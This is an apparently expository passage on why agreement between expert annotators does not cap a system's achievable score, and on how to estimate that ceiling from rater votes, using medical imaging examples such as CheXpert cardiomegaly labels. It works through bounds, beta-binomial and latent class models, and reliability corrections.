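Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, simulated the simplest version of the problem, in which each case is a single number drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. An annotator says yes with a probability that rises with the number, from 50% at 0 to 73% at 1 and 88% at 2. Two such annotators both labelled the same 100 test cases, then split 1,000 training cases evenly between them. A simple statistical model learned from the training labels. The researchers repeated this 100 times.

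The model's F1 score against the annotators averaged 0.67, while the annotators' F1 against each other averaged 0.58. Kappa was about 0.35 between the model and the annotators, and 0.16 between the annotators themselves.

The model matches an annotator more often than two annotators match each other because it is consistent. On a case where annotators say yes 73% of the time, two of them agree about 61% of the time (0.73² + 0.27²). The model has learned that yes is likelier, so it always predicts yes and matches an annotator 73% of the time. Averaged over all cases in this simulation, 67.5% of annotators give the more popular answer, so the ceiling is 67.5%. A kappa of 0.35 corresponds to 67.5% agreement when yes and no are equally common, so the model had practically reached the ceiling.

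The two simulated annotators follow identical rules, so they could equally be one annotator who labels every test case twice. So the rate at which experts agree with themselves, as when the pathologists reread their slides after nine months, is not the limit either.

Richie and colleagues then made the simulation more realistic. They gave the annotators different thresholds for saying yes, made them less random, and hid from the model a second variable that the annotators used. In half of the runs, they also made the model draw its answers at random from its estimated probabilities. The model did worse than the annotators in 8 of the 54 combinations. In all eight, it lacked the hidden variable, and in seven of them its answers were also random. In the eighth, the hidden variable had half the weight of the visible one, and the annotators shared a threshold and answered with very little randomness.

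When the annotators' thresholds differed, the model's lead grew, because it learned a compromise that was closer to each annotator than the annotators were to each other. The model was also ahead in the combination that Richie and colleagues consider realistic, with a kappa of 0.61 between annotators, slightly different thresholds and a hidden variable of modest weight.

The researchers chose settings in which the model would sometimes win and sometimes lose, so 46 wins out of 54 does not estimate how often real systems win. The losses are still informative, because a system that sees only an X-ray may well fall short of the agreement between two doctors who both also use the patient's history.

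### The limits that pairwise agreement sets

An evaluator who knows only how often two experts agree can still work out a range for the ceiling. Suppose that the labels are yes or no, and that each comes from one expert drawn at random from a large pool of exchangeable raters, meaning that swapping one for another does not change the pattern of labels. On a given case, a share m of the pool gives the more popular answer. A system can do no better than to give that answer, which matches the label with probability m. Two experts drawn at random agree on the case if both give the popular answer or both give the other one, so their agreement rate on it is:

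a = m² + (1 − m)²

Rearranging gives (2m − 1)² = 2a − 1, and therefore:

m = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

The ceiling is the average of m over all cases, but the evaluator knows only A, the average of a. Two sets of cases can have the same A but different ceilings.

Suppose two experts agree on 75% of cases (A = 0.75). If all the cases are equally hard, about 85% of experts give the popular answer on each one (0.854² + 0.146² ≈ 0.75), and a system that always gives the popular answer scores about 85%. If instead the experts are unanimous on half of the cases and evenly split on the other half, two experts still agree 75% of the time, because they always agree on the first half and agree by chance on half of the rest. But a system can then score at most 75%, because either answer to an evenly split case matches only half of the experts.

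These two collections are the extremes. The average of several square roots is never more than the square root of their average, so the ceiling can't be higher than the formula gives when A replaces a. And 2a − 1 lies between 0 and 1, where a square root is at least as large as the number itself, so the ceiling can't be lower than A. Together:

A ≤ ceiling ≤ (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

| Agreement between two experts | Ceiling if experts are unanimous on some cases and evenly split on the rest | Ceiling if all cases are equally hard |
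|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 72% |
| 70% | 70% | 82% |
| 75% | 75% | 85% |
| 80% | 80% | 89% |
| 90% | 90% | 95% |

The range is widest when agreement is 62.5%, where it spans 12.5 points. The language model agreed with the three experts on 95.7% of labels, which is within the range of 92.6% to 96.2%. For the ten disputed breast biopsies, the specialists' raw agreement was 64%, and the formula gives a range of 64% to 77%. The ceiling calculated from the votes was about 75%.

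The limits above come from mathematics much older than the debate about annotators. *Nearest neighbor pattern classification* (Cover and Hart, 1967) studied a method that labels a new case by copying the label of the most similar past case. With unlimited past cases, the copied label is in effect a second opinion on an identical case, so the method's error rate is the rate at which two experts disagree. The paper proved the tightest possible bounds on how far this error rate can exceed the lowest possible one. Solving these bounds for the lowest possible error rate gives those limits.

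Beigman Klebanov and Beigman (2009), in *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models*, assume data that puts the ceiling at its lower limit. In their model, annotators always agree on easy cases and flip coins on hard ones. If the mix of yes and no is the same in both groups, kappa estimates the share of easy cases, so a kappa of 0.8 means that about a fifth of the cases are hard. In their work on metaphors, some annotators retracted earlier answers when they saw the same text weeks later, which fits the coin-flip assumption. But Beigman Klebanov and Beigman call the model a simplification, and it does not describe the ten biopsies, several of which split ten to three or eleven to two. An evaluator who has vote counts like these can estimate the ceiling directly instead of giving a range.

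A system that always gives the majority answer scores higher than a typical expert, who sometimes holds the minority view. The same happens with graded scores. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), 80 trained raters marked the same 140 recordings of language learners. The average correlation was 0.39 between two raters, but about 0.6 between one rater and the average of all 80. A system that reproduced the average would therefore match a typical rater much more closely than another rater does, without having any information that the raters as a group lacked.

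The limits depend on how the labels were made. If one expert supplied every label and always applied the same rule, a system could learn that rule and score 100%, even if the expert's colleagues agreed with only 75% of the labels. Majority labels also raise the upper limit. In the example where 85% of experts favour the popular answer on every case, a system that always gives that answer would score about 97.5% against the majority of five experts. A larger panel doesn't help on evenly split cases, because chance still decides its majority. With more than two possible answers, the lower limit is still A, the rate at which two experts agree, but the upper limit rises to √A (87% when A is 0.75). This is because agreement on any case lies between m² and m, where m is the share of experts who favour the most popular answer.

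If the question has a true answer that most experts miss in some cases, the ceiling can fall below A, because it doesn't count points that a system earns by repeating their mistakes.

### Agreement and accuracy against the truth

Xu, Walder and Xu (2023), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, proved that the average accuracy of a group of annotators, measured against the unobserved true labels, is at most the square root of their mean pairwise agreement. If two experts agree on 75% of cases, their average accuracy is at most about 87%.

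Two annotators who are both right must agree, so they agree at least as often as they are both right. Xu and colleagues assume that annotators are positively correlated, meaning that one is at least as likely to be right on cases another gets right as on cases in general. Under that assumption, the chance that both are right is at least the product of their accuracies. Averaging over all pairs shows that the square of the average accuracy is at most the mean agreement.

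Strictly, the mean must include each annotator paired with themselves, which counts as perfect agreement. For three annotators, where each pair agrees on 75% of cases, including these self-pairs raises the bound from 87% to 91%. Xu and colleagues usually leave them out, which gives a tighter estimate that becomes exact as the number of annotators grows.

They pair this with a lower bound on the model's true accuracy, which is its score against the majority label. This bound requires a second assumption, that when the majority is wrong, the model is at least as likely to give the right answer as any particular wrong one. On a yes-or-no task, that means the model is right on at least half of the cases that the majority gets wrong.

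An evaluator can then compare the two bounds. If the model's score against the majority label exceeds the square root of the annotators' agreement, the model is more accurate than the average annotator. Finally, the evaluator calculates how confident they can be in this conclusion, given the number of cases.

Xu and colleagues applied the method to published language models. In one test, five people labelled each of 10,000 pairs of sentences according to whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. The annotators' average accuracy was at most about 88%. The best model scored 91.9%, which gave 99.99% confidence that it was better than the average annotator. On a smaller test of 1,821 sentences, the upper bound on the annotators' average accuracy was 93.9%, and a model's score of 97.1% gave only 62% confidence. Medical test sets are often smaller still. With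 500 cases and a bound of 90%, a model would need to score about 99% to give 95% confidence.

To check the assumptions, Xu and colleagues asked ten people to name the most common colour or shape in each of 100 computer-generated images, where the right answer was known. Both assumptions held. On the harder task, shapes, the stronger of two models was right on 89% of the images that the majority got wrong, and the weaker one on 58%. But these models were trained on generated images rather than the annotators' answers, so they could not learn the annotators' mistakes.

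A medical model can often learn the mistakes that most experts share, because it is trained on their labels. Suppose a large panel of radiologists reads 1,000 X-rays. On 800 of them, every radiologist is right. The other 200 show a subtle sign that their training neglected, and only 40% of the radiologists interpret it correctly. The average radiologist is right on 88% of the X-rays. Any two agree on about 90%, which puts the upper bound on their accuracy at about 95%. A model trained on the radiologists' labels learns to give their most common answer, so it matches the majority label on all 1,000. Its score of 100% exceeds the bound, so by this method it counts as better than the average radiologist. But it is right on only 80% of the X-rays, because it repeats the majority's mistake on the other 200.

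The radiologists satisfy the first assumption here, but the second fails because the model is never right when the majority is wrong. The second assumption can also fail without shared training, if the model and the doctors see the same image and the image does not show the disease.

The first assumption can fail too, when experts have complementary strengths. If two doctors are each right on 80% of yes-or-no cases but are never both wrong on the same case, they agree on only 60%. Without the self-pairs, the formula puts their average accuracy at no more than 77%, below their actual 80%.

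Xu and colleagues recommend collecting some true answers to check the method's assumptions before relying on it. The theorem does not apply to judgments such as atypia, where there is only a range of opinions and no true answer.

### Why low agreement still predicts low scores

The belief that agreement is the limit has survived partly because systems' scores usually rise and fall with agreement. The upper limit falls as agreement falls. When two experts agree on 60% of yes-or-no cases, no system can expect to score more than 72% against one of them. Across the 100 runs of the simple simulation, Richie and colleagues found a correlation of 0.48 between the annotators' agreement and the model's score. An annotator who happens to give the popular answer on most test cases will match both the model and the other annotator more often. Boguslav and Cohen found correlations between agreement and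 score of 0.81 among the 20 systems that had beaten the agreement rate and 0.65 among those that had not.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares agreement among humans with agreement between humans and language models in fourteen studies that had used people to label texts. In the seven studies with higher human agreement, Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.61 between humans and ranged from 0.47 to 0.64 between humans and all but the oldest model. In the other seven, it averaged 0.28 between humans and ranged from 0.29 to 0.44 between humans and the same models. On these more contested tasks, the models agreed with people less than before, but more than people agreed with one another.

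Roberts and colleagues, who built one of the systems that Boguslav and Cohen found, wrote that agreement between annotators indicates how hard a task is but is not an upper bound on a system's performance. *SemClinBr*, a paper on Portuguese clinical notes, quotes the passage.

Treating agreement between two experts as an upper bound can lead researchers to abandon a useful test too early. Richie and colleagues cite Hill, Reichart and Korhonen, who collected new word-similarity ratings in 2015 partly because systems had already reached the level of human agreement on the older sets. The older sets might still have separated good systems from better ones. Similarly, if two doctors agree on 75% of cases and a diagnostic model also scores 75%, the model may have up to ten points left to gain.

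*Explainable Agreement through Simulation for Tasks with Subjective Labels* (Foley, 2018) makes a more cautious and defensible claim, that a system which does better than a realistic simulation of a human may only be learning noise in the dataset. Foley tested several simulations on 343 web pages that people had rated for how controversial they were, using AUC, the chance that a system ranks a controversial page above an uncontroversial one. A simulation that treated the 64% agreement rate as the chance that any label is right had a typical AUC of 0.64, well below the 0.86 that a published system had already reached. Drawing each simulated answer from the ratings that people had given that page raised the AUC to 0.89, and Foley concluded that the dataset could not support claims of further improvement.

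The 0.89 is an expected expert score because it comes from simulating one more human rater. A system that gave the consensus answer on every page could legitimately exceed it. But Foley's suspicion is reasonable when a system has learned from the same raters who supply the test labels, because its extra points may come from habits those raters share. The agreement rate alone is not enough to tell the two explanations apart.

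## Estimating the attainable score from rater data

An evaluator can estimate the ceiling more closely from individual readings than from the agreement rate alone. The evaluator chooses what the labels should represent, collects independent readings, counts the votes on each case, estimates the ceiling, calculates an interval for it and checks the assumptions. This check can invalidate the estimate, as it does for the votes on cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) in CheXpert, where five radiologists labelled 500 chest X-rays and three others took the test.

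### Choosing the target

Suppose that 70% of radiologists would call the heart on a certain X-ray enlarged. A system that answers "enlarged" matches one randomly chosen radiologist 70% of the time and the majority of five radiologists 84% of the time. If a scan later shows that the heart is normal, the answer is wrong. The ceiling therefore depends on whether answers are scored against one reader's label, a majority label or the true condition, and the evaluator has to choose one before calculating the ceiling.

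*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) estimates ceilings for systems that recognise emotions in text, and names the target in every results table to avoid mixing targets. Inoshita notes that such a ceiling holds only for the people, instructions and information used to produce the labels. A panel of chest specialists and a panel of general radiologists could have different ceilings on the same X-rays.

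It is sometimes unclear whether labels reflect a hidden truth at all. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) offers a diagnostic that tests whether a set of labels behaves as if there were one shared truth or shows structured differences between raters.

### Collecting independent readings

The readers should work alone, with the same material and instructions as the people who supply the reference labels. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes a case where the material differed. CIFAR-10, a standard image-recognition test, consists of tiny pictures of animals and vehicles, and its labels in effect date from before the pictures were shrunk. Other researchers later had about 50 people label each shrunken picture. On a simplified version of the test (animal or not), the disagreement among those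 people implied a lowest possible error rate above the 0.05% that an existing model had achieved. The later labellers had a harder task because they saw only the small pictures. The same mistake would arise in medicine if the reference labels came from doctors with the full patient record and the extra readings from doctors who saw only the image.

Unanimous labels are more informative when more readers label each case. In the coin-flip model of Beigman Klebanov and Beigman, readers guess at random on hard cases, so some of their agreements are luck. If two readers agree on 900 of 1,000 cases, up to 125 of those agreements (about 14%) could be luck, at 95% confidence. If five readers are unanimous on 660 of 1,000 cases, at most about 5% of the 660 are luck. Yet kappa is 0.8 for the pair and about 0.64 for the five, so an evaluator who judged by kappa alone would wrongly prefer the pair's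 labels.

The evaluator should also record who gave each answer. Without that record, nobody can tell whether a few unusual readers caused most of the disagreement.

### Counting the votes

Elangovan and colleagues report that the five radiologists split three to two on 142 X-rays, split four to one on 196, and were unanimous on 162. They also give the share of each group that the majority called positive, which lets us recover the number of yes votes on each X-ray. The last column below comes from a model explained in the next steps.

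| Yes votes out of five | X-rays | Pairs of readers who agree | Readers in the majority | X-rays the fitted model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 156 | 100% | 100% | 143 |
| 1 | 123 | 60% | 80% | 119 |
| 2 | 70 | 40% | 60% | 95 |
| 3 | 72 | 40% | 60% | 71 |
| 4 | 73 | 60% | 80% | 48 |
| 5 | 6 | 100% | 100% | 24 |

Five readers make ten pairs. On a three-to-two split, three pairs agree on the majority's side and one on the other, so four of the ten agree. On a four-to-one split, six agree. The average over all 500 X-rays is:

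(142 × 0.4 + 196 × 0.6 + 162 × 1) / 500 = 0.673

If the readers are exchangeable, an agreement rate of 67% puts the ceiling against one reader between 67% and 79%.

### Why vote shares overstate the ceiling

The obvious way to narrow this range is to average the share of readers in the majority:

(142 × 0.6 + 196 × 0.8 + 162 × 1) / 500 = 0.81

But 81% is above the upper limit of 79%. The estimate is too high because a few votes make opinion look more settled than it is. If someone flips a fair coin five times, the more common side comes up at least three times. On average it makes up 69% of the flips, although each side has a 50% chance.

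Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, proposed an equivalent calculation that averages the share of the less popular answer across cases. This gives the lowest possible error rate, called the Bayes error, which is one minus the ceiling. The calculation uses only the shares, not the images, so a hospital could run it without releasing patient data. They proved that the estimate is right on average if the shares are exact, but biased if the shares contain random error, as they do when they come from a few votes.

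Ushio and colleagues then proved that vote shares never overstate the lowest possible error rate on average, so they never understate the ceiling. They also showed where the bias comes from. If a share q of all readers would say yes to a case and m readers vote on it, the bias on that case is at most:

q(1 − q) / (m × |2q − 1|)

With five readers, this worst-case bias is about 2 percentage points when 90% of readers would agree and 24 points when only 60% would, so most of the potential bias comes from contested cases. The bound is too loose with five votes to use as a correction. With the 50 votes per picture in the CIFAR-10 data, the bias in the overall error rate is at most 0.28 points.

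One remedy is to let some readers choose the answer and score it against the others. Inoshita splits each text's annotators into two groups because a ceiling fitted and tested on the same votes adapts to their random errors. For cardiomegaly, the evaluator can take the majority vote of four readers, breaking ties with a coin toss, and compare it with the fifth reader's answer. Averaged over every choice of the fifth reader, the two match on all the unanimous X-rays, 80% of the four-to-one splits and 30% of the three-to-two splits, or 72% overall. This figure tends to be too low because four readers sometimes choose the answer less popular in the profession. If the readers are exchangeable, the ceiling should therefore lie between about 72% and 79%.

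### Fitting a spread of opinion

A single estimate requires an assumption about how opinion varies from one X-ray to the next. The beta-binomial model assumes that each X-ray has its own share of readers who would say yes, and that each reader votes yes independently with that probability. It also assumes that the shares follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, a and b. The average share is a / (a + b), and the chance-corrected agreement between two readers is 1 / (a + b + 1).

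The radiologists said yes in 801 of their 2,500 readings, or 32%. Two people guessing at that rate would agree 56.5% of the time, so Fleiss's kappa is:

(0.673 − 0.565) / (1 − 0.565) = 0.25

This makes a + b about 3. Since a is 32% of the total, a is about 1 and b about 2. With these values, the share of readers who favour the more popular answer is equally likely to fall anywhere between 50% and 100%. Its average, 75%, is the estimated ceiling when scoring against one reader.

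The ceiling against the majority of five is higher. If a share m of readers favours the popular answer, at least three of five choose it with probability:

10m³(1 − m)² + 5m⁴(1 − m) + m⁵

This is 68% when m is 0.6, 90% when m is 0.75 and 99% when m is 0.9. Averaged over all values of m from 0.5 to 1, it is 84%. Under the same model, a sixth reader would match the majority of five on 71% of X-rays, which is the expected expert score.

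For other values of a and b, an evaluator can get the corresponding figures by simulating many cases, drawing a share for each, drawing five votes with that share as the probability, and counting how often the majority picks the more popular answer.

*Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) fits a separate beta distribution to each text. It trains a model on vote counts, such as three out of five, so that the predictions can distinguish texts that readers will disagree about from texts the model has little information about.

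### Putting an interval round the estimate

The 500 X-rays are a sample, and another 500 would give slightly different votes. To estimate how much this affects the results, the evaluator draws 500 X-rays at random from the original 500, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the agreement rate and the ceiling. The evaluator does this about 1,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results for each measure form its 95% confidence interval. For cardiomegaly, the interval is roughly 65% to 69% for the agreement rate and roughly 73% to 77% for the ceiling against one reader.

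The five readers are also a sample, and a much smaller one. The simplest check of their effect on the estimate is to leave out each reader in turn and recalculate. An evaluator can also draw readers at random with repeats, but must then skip any pair that contains the same reader twice, because it always agrees and would inflate the agreement rate. Both methods require a record of who cast each vote, which the cardiomegaly counts do not include.

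The choice of method can matter more than either kind of sampling. Inoshita compared several methods on short texts with about three annotators each. With seven categories of emotion, the lowest possible error rate was 26% when estimated from raw vote shares and 39% with an estimator designed for small samples. A published classifier had an error rate of 39%, so it could improve by 13 points or not at all, depending on the method. Inoshita therefore makes only the one claim that held under every method, that at least a third of the classifier's errors were unavoidable.

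For yes-or-no labels in the same collection, the estimated lowest possible error rate is 2.7% using vote shares, 3.7% using a beta-binomial model and 11.2% using the small-sample estimator. With only three votes per case, the estimate depends heavily on the method.

### Checking that the readers are exchangeable

The fitted model predicts 24 X-rays with five yes votes and 48 with four, but the actual counts were 6 and 73. Changing a and b can't fix this, because the votes violate the model's assumption of exchangeability.

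Readers said yes to an X-ray less often when all four other readers had said yes than when only three had. In 103 of the 2,500 readings, the other four had all said yes, and the remaining reader agreed in 30 (29%). In 436 readings, three of the other four had said yes, and the remaining reader said yes in 292 (67%). If the readers are exchangeable, the first percentage should be higher than the second.

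A likely explanation is that one of the five hardly ever reported an enlarged heart, which would turn many unanimous verdicts into four-to-one splits. The three radiologists who took the test also differed widely in how readily they said yes. On average they flagged 68% of the X-rays that the majority called positive, with a standard deviation of 19 points.

Their scores provide a second check. The model's predictions below use the votes that the panel actually cast on each X-ray.

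| Panel's vote | X-rays | Predicted score of a further reader | Average score of the three held-out readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three to two | 142 | 56% | 66% |
| Four to one | 196 | 70% | 79% |
| Unanimous | 162 | 87% | 98% |
| All | 500 | 72% | 81% |

The held-out readers scored about ten points higher than predicted at every level of agreement. There were only three readers, but their overall scores had a standard deviation of only three points, so the gap is unlikely to be luck.

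One strict reader could explain part of the gap. If one radiologist said no to every X-ray except the six unanimous positives, the other four would agree with one another 71% of the time, and a beta-binomial model fitted to those four would fit their votes much better. That model predicts that another reader like them would match the panel's majority on 75% of X-rays. The remaining six points could mean that the panel had other unusual readers or that the held-out readers were better.

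The 84% figure is therefore not a safe ceiling for scores against the majority label. An unusual reader lowers the agreement rate, but the other four usually outvote them, so the majority label is steadier than the model predicts. A system that scored 86% would not necessarily be copying the panel's mistakes. The average score of the three held-out readers shows that the ceiling is at least about 81%, and their majority vote would probably give a better lower limit.

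The upper limit of 79% also fails when the target is the label from one randomly chosen panel member, because that limit assumes exchangeable readers. If the readers voted independently, the ceiling still lies between the agreement rate of 67% and the vote-share figure of 81%, a wide but defensible range.

### Giving each reader an error rate

If readers differ in accuracy and the question has a true answer, a better model gives each reader separate error rates. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the standard version in 1979. For yes-or-no labels, the unknowns are the share of patients who are ill and each reader's sensitivity and specificity. When there are more than two possible answers, each reader has a table of how often they give each answer for each true state. *Label Curation Using Agentic AI* (2026) uses the same structure, with a hidden true label for each case and a reliability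 matrix for each annotator.

The algorithm goes back and forth between guessing the truth and grading the readers:

1. Set each patient's probability of being ill to the share of readers who said yes.
2. Estimate the share of patients who are ill as the average of these probabilities. Estimate each reader's sensitivity as the share of the probably ill to whom they said yes, counting each patient in proportion to their probability. Estimate specificity from the probably healthy in the same way.
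3. Recalculate each patient's odds of being ill. Start from the overall odds. For each yes, multiply by that reader's sensitivity divided by their false-alarm rate. For each no, multiply by their miss rate divided by their specificity.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

The final probabilities show how likely each reference label is to be right. Their average over all the labels estimates the ceiling.

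The cardiomegaly counts do not show which reader cast which vote, so a model fitted to them has to assume that all five readers have the same error rates. In the model that best matches the average vote and the agreement among pairs and triples of readers, 50% of the X-rays show an enlarged heart. Readers detect 55% of these and raise a false alarm on 9% of the others. Because false alarms are rare in this model, an X-ray with two yes votes out of five has an 83% chance of showing an enlarged heart, even though its majority label is no. The majority label would be right on 79% of X-rays, so a perfect detector would score 79% against it.

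But the three held-out radiologists scored 81% against those labels. Radiologists could beat a perfect detector if they shared the panel's mistakes, but the model assumes that readers make mistakes independently. So at least one of its assumptions is wrong, and we already know from the votes that the five readers have different error rates.

This method is a form of latent class analysis, which usually assumes that readers' mistakes are independent once the patient's true state is fixed. Huh, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Expert-Determined Reference Standards in Evaluating the Diagnostic Performance*, tested the method on 100 chest X-rays, 50 from patients with pathology-confirmed lung cancer and 50 from people with normal CT scans. Ten chest radiologists read them all. The latent class labels identified 72.6% of the cancers with no false alarms, slightly more than the 68.8% identified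 by a majority vote of seven radiologists.

Even so, more than a quarter of the cancers got the label "healthy". Eight of the 50 were not visible on the X-ray, and no analysis of the votes can recover a cancer that every reader missed. When Huh and colleagues used the latent class labels as the reference, ten other radiologists appeared to find 83.2% of the cancers, but they actually found 66.4%.

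The latent class labels were right on 86.3% of the X-rays, so that is the ceiling. A commercial detection system scored 92.7% against them, although it was right on only 91.0% of the X-rays. It exceeded the ceiling because it tended to miss the same cancers as the radiologists. Huh and colleagues suggest that it did so because it was trained on visible cancers chosen by experts. Without the pathology results, an evaluator could not have discovered these shared misses directly from the ten radiologists' votes.

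### What two readers cannot show

Many medical data sets have only two readings per case, which are too few to estimate readers' error rates without further assumptions. Suppose two radiologists each read 100 X-rays. Both say yes to 35, both say no to 35, and they disagree on 30, with each saying yes to 15 of these. If half of the patients are ill, two explanations fit these results equally well. Both radiologists could be right 82% of the time and make independent mistakes, or the first could always be right and the second right 70% of the time. Against the first radiologist's labels, a perfect system would score 82% under the first explanation and 100% under the second.

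Two readers' answers provide too little data to estimate the model's five unknowns, which are the share of patients who are ill and two error rates for each reader. Their answers can form four possible pairs, whose frequencies must add up to 100%, so the data supply only three independent figures.

| Readers per case | Independent figures in the data | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
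| 4 | 15 | 9 |
| 5 | 31 | 11 |

Three readers provide just enough figures to solve for the unknowns, leaving none to test the model. Four or more make a test possible. Swapping "ill" and "healthy" throughout still gives a second solution that fits equally well, so the evaluator has to assume that readers are right more often than wrong.

Extra assumptions can substitute for a third reader. Omurtag and Fenton assume that a reader is equally accurate on ill and healthy patients, and so calculate the reader's accuracy from kappa and the share of patients who are ill. Without that assumption, their method gives a range of values. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) recovers the error rates of two coders by using other information about each item and assuming that coders are right more than half of the time. Such methods are useful when a third reading is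 impossible, but a third reading of even part of the test set is usually easier to defend.

### Using a doctor's stated confidence

Evaluators can also ask a doctor how likely a diagnosis is instead of collecting several votes. If a radiologist's stated probabilities were exact, the method of Ishida and colleagues would give the ceiling directly. But people who say 70% may be right 90% of the time, or 50%, so the resulting ceiling could be wrong.

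Ushio and colleagues correct for this with one yes-or-no label per case, drawn from the labels the system will have to match. They order the cases by stated confidence, then find the non-decreasing sequence of probabilities closest to the labels. Suppose the labels of six cases, from least to most confident, are no, no, yes, no, yes, yes. The third and fourth are out of order, so the method gives both a probability of 50%. It gives the first two 0% and the last two 100%. The average chance of the less likely answer is (0.5 + 0.5) / 6, or 17%, so the ceiling is 83%. A real study needs far more than six cases, because the error shrinks only with the cube root of the number of cases.

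Ushio and colleagues proved that the method converges on the correct ceiling if the doctor ranks the cases correctly, even if every stated percentage is wrong. Calibrated percentages are not enough without a correct ranking. If half the patients are ill, a doctor who says 50% for every patient is perfectly calibrated, but the method would put the ceiling at 50% even if a good system could tell every ill patient from every healthy one.

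### Graded scores

When doctors give scores instead of yes-or-no answers, such as ratings of a rash's severity, evaluators usually measure how well a system's scores correlate with the doctors'. The ceiling then depends on reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between patients rather than differences between doctors' readings. If doctors are exchangeable and their errors are independent, reliability equals the correlation between two doctors' scores.

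Each doctor's score can be modeled as a consensus value plus a random error. If the consensus accounts for a share r of the variance, two doctors' scores correlate at r, because they have only the consensus in common. The consensus itself correlates with one doctor's score at √r, which is the ceiling because a system can do no better than reproduce the consensus. Dividing a system's observed correlation with one doctor's score by √r estimates the system's correlation with the consensus. Statisticians call this the correction for attenuation.

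Averaging several doctors cancels some of the random error. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k doctors:

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If two dermatologists' scores correlate at 0.43, the results are:

| Doctors averaged | Reliability | Highest possible correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 0.89 |

A system that correlates at 0.60 with the average of three dermatologists therefore correlates at about 0.72 with the consensus (0.60 / 0.83). The 80 raters of language learners provide a rough check on the square-root rule. Pairs of raters correlated at 0.39 on average, so a single rater should correlate with the consensus at about 0.62 (√0.39). The observed correlation was about 0.6.

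Low reliability can make a system seem to have learned much less than it has. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), people rated how safe streets looked in photographs, and a single rating had a reliability of 0.138. The highest possible correlation was 0.37 with one rating per photograph, 0.74 with the study's average of 7.4 ratings and 0.87 with twenty. The system's correlation of 0.26 was about 35% of the 0.74 maximum, so noisy ratings explained only part of the shortfall.

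The same method works for the cardiomegaly votes if the evaluator treats the share of yes votes as a score. With a kappa of 0.25, a system's predicted share could have a correlation of at most 0.50 with one reader's answers and 0.79 with the average of five. Like the beta-binomial estimates, these figures assume exchangeable readers.

Like raw agreement, reliability depends on the mix of cases. It falls if a test set contains only severe rashes, because the real differences between patients are then small. The square-root rule also cannot detect an error that most doctors share, because the error becomes part of the consensus.

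### Two panels and the square-root rule

A similar rule applies to yes-or-no labels from two panels. The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation between two sets of yes-or-no answers, and it equals kappa when both sets have the same proportion of yes answers. If the panels make independent mistakes, the phi between them equals a perfect detector's phi with one panel multiplied by its phi with the other. If the panels are also equally accurate, a perfect detector's phi with either one is the square root of the phi between them.

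Suppose half of the patients are ill and each panel is right 90% of the time for both ill and healthy patients, with independent errors. The panels agree on 82% of patients, which gives a phi of 0.64. A perfect detector agrees with either panel on 90% of patients, which gives a phi of 0.80, the square root of 0.64.

The rule also works for rare diseases. Suppose that 5% of people are ill and that each panel has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. The phi between the two panels is only 0.41, which looks like poor agreement, and a perfect detector would have a phi of 0.64 with either panel. An evaluator who knows only that the panels' kappa is 0.41 can calculate the same ceiling without knowing their sensitivity or specificity.

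If one panel is more accurate than the other, the rule gives only the product of the two ceilings. A phi of 0.64 between panels could mean a ceiling of 0.80 against each, or 1.00 against one and 0.64 against the other. If the panels share mistakes, the phi between them rises and the estimated ceiling is too high. Two panels from different hospitals are therefore a better basis for the rule than two from the same hospital, but both can still miss a cancer that is invisible on an X-ray.

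### Peak Ground Truth

In *Approaching Peak Ground Truth*, Kofler, Wahle and colleagues (2023) ask when developers should stop trying to raise a score. They define Peak Ground Truth as the point beyond which closer agreement with the reference labels no longer improves real-world performance. For example, if 15% of yes-or-no labels are wrong, the peak is at the 85% ceiling.

Kofler and colleagues work mainly on medical images in which experts outline structures such as tumours. In one kind of microscopy, a cell looks larger or smaller depending on a brightness setting, so the expert's outline depends partly on that setting. They suggest placing the best attainable score between two measurable limits. The lower limit is the agreement between different experts, and the upper limit is experts' agreement with their own earlier outlines. In their view, a system that scores above the upper limit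 has begun to fit random errors in the labels.

The upper limit is unreliable for the same reason that agreement between experts is. In the example with 15% wrong labels, suppose each expert's mistakes are random slips. Two experts then agree on 74.5% of cases (0.85² + 0.15²), and an expert who repeats the task agrees with their earlier answers at the same rate. Both limits are therefore 74.5%, but the peak is at 85%. A developer who stopped at 74.5% would miss more than ten points of real improvement.

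If the mistakes are instead habits that all the experts share, both limits are 100%, but the peak is still at 85%. Kofler and colleagues acknowledge this second problem, that systematic errors make both limits too high. The first problem can also affect outlines, since a system that always drew an expert's typical outline would probably match a new outline by that expert better than the expert's previous outline did.

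## Comparing systems when experts split on many cases

A ceiling shows how high a score can go, but evaluators usually want to know which of two systems is better, or whether a system is as good as a doctor. Wrong labels shrink the gap between two systems' scores, and labels are least reliable on the cases that split the experts. Evaluators can score those cases separately, or score systems against the experts' individual answers instead of a single label per case.

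### The score to expect at each level of agreement

Elangovan and colleagues model a further expert's answer as the toss of a weighted coin. If a share p of the original experts voted for the majority label, the further expert also chooses it with probability p, independently on each case. The expected accuracy is then p, and the chance of matching at least r of N labels comes from the binomial distribution:

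P(score ≥ r) = sum, for k from r to N, of C(N, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(N − k)

Here C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases from N.

| Chance of matching each label | Chance of scoring 80% or more on 100 cases | Chance of scoring 80% or more on 10 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | about 1 in 2 billion | 5% |
| 60% | about 1 in 60,000 | 17% |
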